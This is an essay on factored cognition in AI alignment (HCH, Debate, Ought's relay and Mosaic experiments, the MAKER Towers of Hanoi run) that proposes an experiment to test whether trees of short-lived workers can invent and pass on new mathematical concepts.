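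Checking a definition can therefore be easier than finding it, because the judge considers only one candidate and, in the end, one statement about it. The debate never goes through the rest of the tree of arguments, but the rest still matters because the first debater doesn't know which statement her opponent will pick. An overseer can read the definition and the path the debate took, but can't see how the debater found the definition. The formula shows what HCH lacks but doesn't supply it. Somebody still has to train a debater who can invent uniform convergence, and the invention takes place inside that debater.

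The judge may also have to remember more than one statement. When Harth presented an example debate about prime numbers, a commenter complained that he couldn't judge the final statement alone because its symbols had been defined earlier. Harth agreed that statements can depend on earlier ones, so later ones tend to be harder to verify. But he said the debater can keep this manageable by mentioning only the properties of an object that the argument needs, much as a specification does.

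Another reader asked Harth where definitions of new concepts fit into his formal model. He answered that they aren't part of it, and that the model assumes the first debater uses terms consistently. In a real debate, the opponent would need some form of cross-examination to enforce this. Otherwise, the first debater could use "uniform" in one statement to mean one $n$ for all points, and in another to mean one $n$ near each point. This is a significant gap for anyone who hopes to use Debate to introduce concepts, though it seems easier to fill than the gap left by a missing oracle.

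Harth is more optimistic about Debate than about HCH. A judge can't acquire many new primitives either, but he thinks following arguments takes only a limited set of skills, since formal logic reduces proofs to a few kinds of steps. He put the chance that Debate won't fail for fundamental reasons at about 80%, and the chance that its ideal version works at perhaps 60%. He explained that the higher figure includes cases where practical problems stop Debate first. One such problem is that an honest debater may know a long argument is wrong without being able to find the false step. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a worker may split her question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and from the top of the tree this can look like a good split unless somebody examines the entire tree.

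Even a perfect debate about continuity wouldn't show that uniform convergence is the condition worth having. The minimal repair, which requires only one $n$ near each point, makes the same theorem true, so a debater could propose it and win. To favour uniform convergence, the judge would have to ask for a condition that also preserves areas. The debater could then argue that if $f_n$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere between $a$ and $b$, the areas differ by at most $(b-a)\varepsilon$, an argument as easy to check as the detour. But the judge would first have to know that areas matter, and she might learn that only from a worker in another branch.

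## How to test whether a concept was invented and passed on

The programming relay that Ought ran from September to November 2018 is probably the closest anyone has come to testing these ideas on people. It used problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed a shared document of notes and a code editor to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

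In total, 103 programmers volunteered. They worked for about 48 hours, started 40 problems, and solved four. Of the 40 problems, 25 had chains of more than five people.

That result doesn't clearly show failure, because 48 hours spread over 40 problems is only 72 minutes per problem. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, and Ought expected the relay to be much slower, so many of the chains probably ended too early. Ought also didn't run a careful comparison with people working alone.

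On two of the problems, players could have passed on a new concept perfectly without affecting the score. One had the longest chain, with 41 players who worked for almost seven hours in total. They were counting numbers that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program recorded the digits it had used so far, but one line failed to mark the first digit. The mistake was still there after the last turn, since it was hard to find in a large program in the ten minutes each player had. On the other problem, 13 attempts got within 0.00000001 of the right answer but still counted as unsolved.

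Some habits helped. Players began to label their notes with brackets and strikethroughs so that the next person knew what to skip. Some spent a turn tidying the document and listing next steps. One player found self-contained steps useful, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Ought (2018) also recommends writing a test for each piece of a solution, which might have caught the 41-player bug. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, came to think first about what each subtask should return to the person who asked for it, which is close to writing a specification.

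Ought warned against concluding much from the relay. Some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either, and players needed several attempts to learn to leave the next player in a good position instead of getting as far as possible themselves. Goldhaber later said it was unclear whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

### Ought's experiments with trees

A relay differs from a tree in what each person can see and whether she can get help. A relay player can read the original problem and everything her predecessors wrote, while a worker deep in a tree sees only her own question. But the worker can ask for help and get answers before her time is up. A relay player who needed a primality test had to write it herself or leave a note, and her turn was over by the time the test existed. So the relay tested whether successors can continue from notes, but it didn't test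 delegation.

Ought tested delegation with its Mosaic app. By the end of 2018, it had held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds per page.

The group needed at least one to two hours for a question that takes one person five to ten minutes, so they finished only a few questions. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part.

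The 90-second limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting the amount of text, for example to 400 characters in and 400 out. The bare definition of uniform convergence fits in 400 characters, but the 240-word message takes roughly 1,300. This limit would exclude most of what makes a definition usable unless workers could also send pointers.

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and instead asked them to judge answers written by experts. One reason, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), was that any interesting task required an extremely large tree. The trees for judging answers also grew large. In one extreme case, 22 people took 195 turns on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching an answer.

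Ought had hoped that participants would develop good strategies for splitting questions just by playing, but they mostly found tricks that depended on the rules of the game. Ought decided that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on strategies, and gave the job to its own staff. This slightly favours the view that a single node has to invent a new concept, since a general strategy is a kind of new concept. But no tree was working on the question of which strategy to use, so Ought's experience doesn't test what a tree could have found.

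In the last of these experiments, Ought (2020) had experts write claims about film reviews and break the arguments for them into steps. Each participant judged one step without seeing the others. For 49 arguments with two levels, the combined judgments were right 69% of the time, compared with 55% when participants saw only the main claim. However, Ought chose the scoring settings after seeing the data, and under another setting the two-level figure fell to 55%. The experts had already come up with the arguments, so the participants only had to check them.

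The later outputs Ought lists are a software library and a tutorial for programs built from language models, both from 2022. None of the experiments measured whether one person's new concept helped another.

### An experiment that both sides expected to fail

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considers the relay a predictable failure, though he made this criticism in a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were usually kinder. According to his account, which came from a participant, the shared document was mostly useless and people kept repeating work. Eventually someone, supposedly often the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

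Wentworth thinks anyone who has worked at a company should have expected this. Companies have strong reasons to divide thinking well but still struggle to do it. For example, a business owner and a lawyer usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows contract law would write alone. He thinks everyday experience provides far more evidence of this kind than any experiment could.

His account of the relay is only partly right. On one problem, three attempts built quickly on each other and reached the correct answer. Even if the account of the lone solver is true, it applies to problems that a skilled person can solve in ten minutes without a tree.

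Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about alignment, objected that much of the trouble in real organisations comes from people wanting different things. He argued that copies of one person wouldn't have this problem, and that HCH also has unlimited free labour. Wentworth answered that startups he had worked at, with about twenty people who shared a goal, still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter, who had worked on many design teams, said that ten people can design a better product than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other. He expected a hundred people with a tenth of the time each to fail completely.

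Rohin Shah thought HCH differs from a company in two other ways. Every worker is the same model, so designers can develop an elaborate way of working once and use it everywhere, while a company has to teach it to each employee. Training could also approximate trees vastly larger than any company. Wentworth accepted the first point but replied to the second that organisations seem to get worse as they grow.

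Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. He expected one hard problem to take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. On an easier problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four and just work out the answer. Because a supporter and a critic of HCH both expected the relay to go badly, its failure gives little reason to prefer one view to the other.

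Harth was 85% confident that Ought would *not* demonstrate success on a harder test, something like using a strong HCH tree to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook when the workers don't know the material and have at most 30 minutes each. Before he wrote his series of posts on factored cognition, he would have said 50% to 60%.

Shah agreed with the prediction but disagreed about its implications for HCH. He had never expected a small number of people to manage this without additional tricks, and he doubted that Ought had either. Ought had long talked about making trees larger with automation and caching. He thought Ought chose tasks where success would be strong evidence for factored cognition, even though failure would be weak evidence against it. Harth's prediction has held up, since Ought's list of outputs includes no such demonstration, but the list includes no serious attempt at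 one either.

A better test would be one where Harth and Shah expect different results. Harth would expect workers with little time to keep failing at some level of difficulty no matter how many of them there are, while Shah would expect a larger tree to get further. To test this, researchers have to vary the number of workers separately from the time each worker has.

### A million steps with the method supplied

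*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models can carry out a long task in tiny pieces without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. The system, MAKER, used a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move.

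Even a worker who errs only once in a thousand moves would have almost no chance of getting a million right. MAKER therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer led every other by $k$ votes. If workers are right with probability $p$ and all their mistakes are the same wrong answer, the chance of getting $s$ moves right is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With $p = 0.999$, this is about 35% for $k = 2$ and 99.9% for $k = 3$. Meyerson and colleagues used $k = 3$, and MAKER made no errors.

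This is strong evidence that short-lived workers can reliably follow a method. But every prompt contained the method, along with the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, distinguishing insight from execution and leaving insight to future work. They also report promising early results with a version that splits up tasks itself, but they tested it on multiplication of long numbers, where the way to split the problem is well known.

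The features that made MAKER reliable could suppress a new idea. Suppose one worker in twenty thinks of uniform convergence and the other nineteen all suggest the same poor repair. By the same formula, a vote with $k = 3$ picks uniform convergence about once in 6,860 tries. MAKER also discards unusually long answers because they tend to be signs of confusion in this puzzle, but on a harder problem a long answer might come from the only worker making progress.

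*QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems without a method supplied in advance. One agent writes a plan made of precise mathematical statements and marks the most novel and difficult one as the key step. A single prover then writes the complete proof. Both the plan and the proof therefore come from agents that see the whole problem. Marking the key step would be useful in a test of HCH, because researchers could check whether a tree had divided that step or handed it to one worker.

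The puzzle wouldn't test invention even if MAKER's prompts left out the method. Language models suggest that method most often when they aren't given one, so they would reproduce it from memory.

### Mathematics that nobody has seen

The test has to use a concept that the workers don't already know. This is fairly easy with people. Researchers could recruit students who know limits but have never taken a course in analysis, and use uniform convergence as the concept.

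Language models are trained on textbooks, so they may remember a concept rather than invent it. Changing the numbers in a familiar problem isn't enough to rule this out. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) found that models memorise in subtler ways than repeating a known solution. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of mathematics so that most of what a model remembers is wrong, but a program can still check its answers. A test of HCH could also use invented rules.

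The following puzzle and the test built on it are illustrations. A player has a string of the letters *a* and *b*. She may replace *aa* with *b* or *bb* with *a*, and she may make either replacement in reverse. Can she turn *aabab* into *b*?

She can keep trying moves, but failing to find a route never proves that there isn't one, because strings can grow and there are endlessly many moves to try. Suppose instead that she counts 1 for each *a* and 2 for each *b*, adds these up, and takes the remainder after dividing by 3. Call this remainder the string's *tolm*. No move changes the tolm, because *aa* and *b* both count 2, while *bb* counts 4 and *a* counts 1, which leave the same remainder. The tolm of *aabab* is 1 and the tolm of *b* is 2, so no route connects them.

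A current model would probably find this quickly, because looking for an unchanging quantity is a standard trick. The example shows how the test would work, but a real test would need concepts that are harder to find.

### Five versions of the message

It is best to test passing on and inventing separately, since a tree that failed at both together would leave it unclear which one went wrong. To test passing on, the researchers write the concept themselves and give fresh workers one of five messages:

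1. **No definition.** The worker gets only the rules and the question.
2. **Name only.** She also reads that it helps to think about a string's tolm.
3. **Definition.** She learns how to calculate the tolm.
4. **Definition with specification.** She also learns that no move changes the tolm, and that a player can turn any string into any other with the same tolm, as long as neither is empty.
5. **Full derivation.** She also gets the proofs, and a record of how somebody found the concept.

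The name-only version shows how much workers gain just from hearing that a useful quantity exists. The name has to be meaningless, because if the researchers called the tolm "charge", anyone who remembered from physics that charge is conserved would have a large hint.

Someone has to check the definitions and proofs first, so that an error in a message isn't mistaken for a failure to use it. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) similarly uses human-verified subquestions in its main experiments, so that badly split questions don't distort its comparison of prompting methods.

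Questions should vary in how much they reveal about how to answer them. "What is the tolm of *abba*?" requires only a calculation, while the question about *aabab* requires the worker to notice that the concept applies. A third kind changes the rules, for example by also letting the player replace *ab* with *b*. She can now turn *a* into *bb*, then *aab*, then *ab*, and finally *b*. A worker who trusts the old specification will say that *a* can't become *b*, because they have different tolms. One who knows why the original moves preserve the tolm can check the new rule and see that it changes the tolm. The full derivation, if it helps at all, should help with questions like this.

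### What to measure

The main measure is the share of questions that workers answer correctly in a fixed time, which must include the time they spend reading the message. Otherwise, longer messages would have an unfair advantage. The researchers should also report reading time separately, because a message that takes forty minutes to read may help one worker but would be far too long to send to a thousand.

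Researchers can measure unprompted use by putting the message in a library with a hundred others and asking questions that don't mention it. They should also remove the message for some workers and see whether those workers do worse, because the studies of lemma libraries showed that counting how often workers open a message or repeat its name isn't enough. Some questions should seem to need the tolm but not actually need it, to catch workers who apply it everywhere.

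Rederivation is harder to detect. Researchers can count the steps in a worker's written record that prove facts already in her message, but a model may do some of this work without writing it down. A more reliable test is to include in the message a property that takes much longer to prove than the time allowed. If workers with an hour succeed by using a fact that takes experts a day to prove, they can't have rebuilt the understanding behind it.

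The test should also include a single agent with the same amount of computing. Suppose finding the concept takes 200 units of work, and each of 90 workers then spends 5 units on a question. The total is 650 units, so a single agent without the concept should get about 7.2 units per question, not 5. A second version of this agent should work through all 90 questions in a row with the full 650 units and keep what it learns. This version is a stronger comparison for HCH because it could find the tolm on the third question and use it on the remaining 87.

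### How many questions

Suppose workers without the definition solve 30% of the questions and workers with it solve 50%. The usual formula for the number of questions needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.3\times0.7+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.5-0.3)^2} \approx 90 .$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 40% from 50% would take about 385 questions per group.

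The five messages and the single agent make six groups, with 540 attempts in total. If each attempt takes one person an hour, the test takes 540 hours of work, more than eleven times as much as the whole relay. The test is much cheaper with language models, and fresh copies of one model can try the same question in every group without remembering earlier attempts.

It would be better to invent fifteen concepts and ask six questions about each than to ask ninety questions about the tolm, which would only provide evidence about that one concept. Answers to questions about the same concept tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than answers to unrelated questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the researchers would need twice as many questions, which means thirty concepts with six questions each. They should also fix the scoring rules and the main comparisons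 in advance, given how much Ought's results on film reviews changed with the settings.

### Testing whether the tree can invent

In the other half of the test, a tree gets a new puzzle and no definition. Judges can score the definition it produces by giving it to fresh workers and seeing whether their answers improve. They shouldn't score the tree by whether it finds the concept the researchers had in mind, since it may find a different one that works as well. Wentworth raised the danger that messages may spread through a tree because they are appealing and not because they are right. This test also guards against that, because a definition that every branch adopts would still score zero if it helped nobody.

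The researchers can then divide the same 100 hours of work into, for example, 600 turns of ten minutes, 100 turns of an hour, ten turns of ten hours, or a single turn by one agent. If only the longer turns produce useful definitions, the inventing has to happen inside one node, at least for puzzles of that difficulty. To test Shah's view, they should also keep the turns short and make the tree ten and then a hundred times as large. To keep down the cost, they could use what Ought calls "oracles", people with full information and no time limit, to answer the routine subquestions, so that most of the limited workers' time goes to the conceptual step.

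The test also needs puzzles that a tree can solve without a new concept. If a tree fails on those too, it may just have had bad software or careless workers, as the relay may have.

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) ran a useful control of this kind in *Nothing from Something*. They trained models about the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 short sums that never used zero as a number, though the digit appeared in answers such as 10. They tested the models on sums like $3-3$ and $2+6+0$. The models failed, but they had no such trouble when the researchers held out a different digit, so the problem was specific to zero.

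Tens or hundreds of examples containing zero improved the results substantially, and models that had first learned English needed about half as many. These models are tiny by current standards and worked alone, so their failure is weak evidence about what a tree of strong models could do. But the experiment shows how hard it is to hide a concept. Zeng and colleagues removed mathematical symbols from the English text but converted most numerals into words, so the models may still have read the word "zero". Inventing new concepts for a test is probably easier than removing old ones from the training text.

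### What each result would mean

| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Short turns produce definitions that help fresh workers about as much as those from long turns | A tree can invent concepts and share them, as Christiano hoped |
| Only long turns produce useful definitions, but fresh workers use them well | One node has to invent the concept, and the tree can do the rest |
| Short turns produce more useful definitions as the tree grows | Shah's defence of very large trees |
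| Fresh workers gain little from a definition and specification, even when the question names the concept | Harth's translation problem |
| Workers succeed when the question names the concept but fail when they have to notice it | Byrnes's objection that nobody is left to speak up |
| A single agent with equal computing does better throughout | Splitting the work costs capability, and needs a justification in terms of oversight |

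Several of these could be true at once. For example, workers might use a definition well when the question names it, overlook it when the question doesn't, and depend on a long-lived node to find it in the first place.

Success on single concepts would also not show how far a tree can build on its own inventions. To test that, the researchers could define a second concept using the first, a third using the second, and so on, and give workers only the specification of the latest one. If workers at each new layer succeed 90% as often as at the layer before, after seven layers, the median depth in one count of Mathlib, they would succeed only 48% as often as at the start. If the success rate stays level, the specifications contain what workers need to use each new concept.
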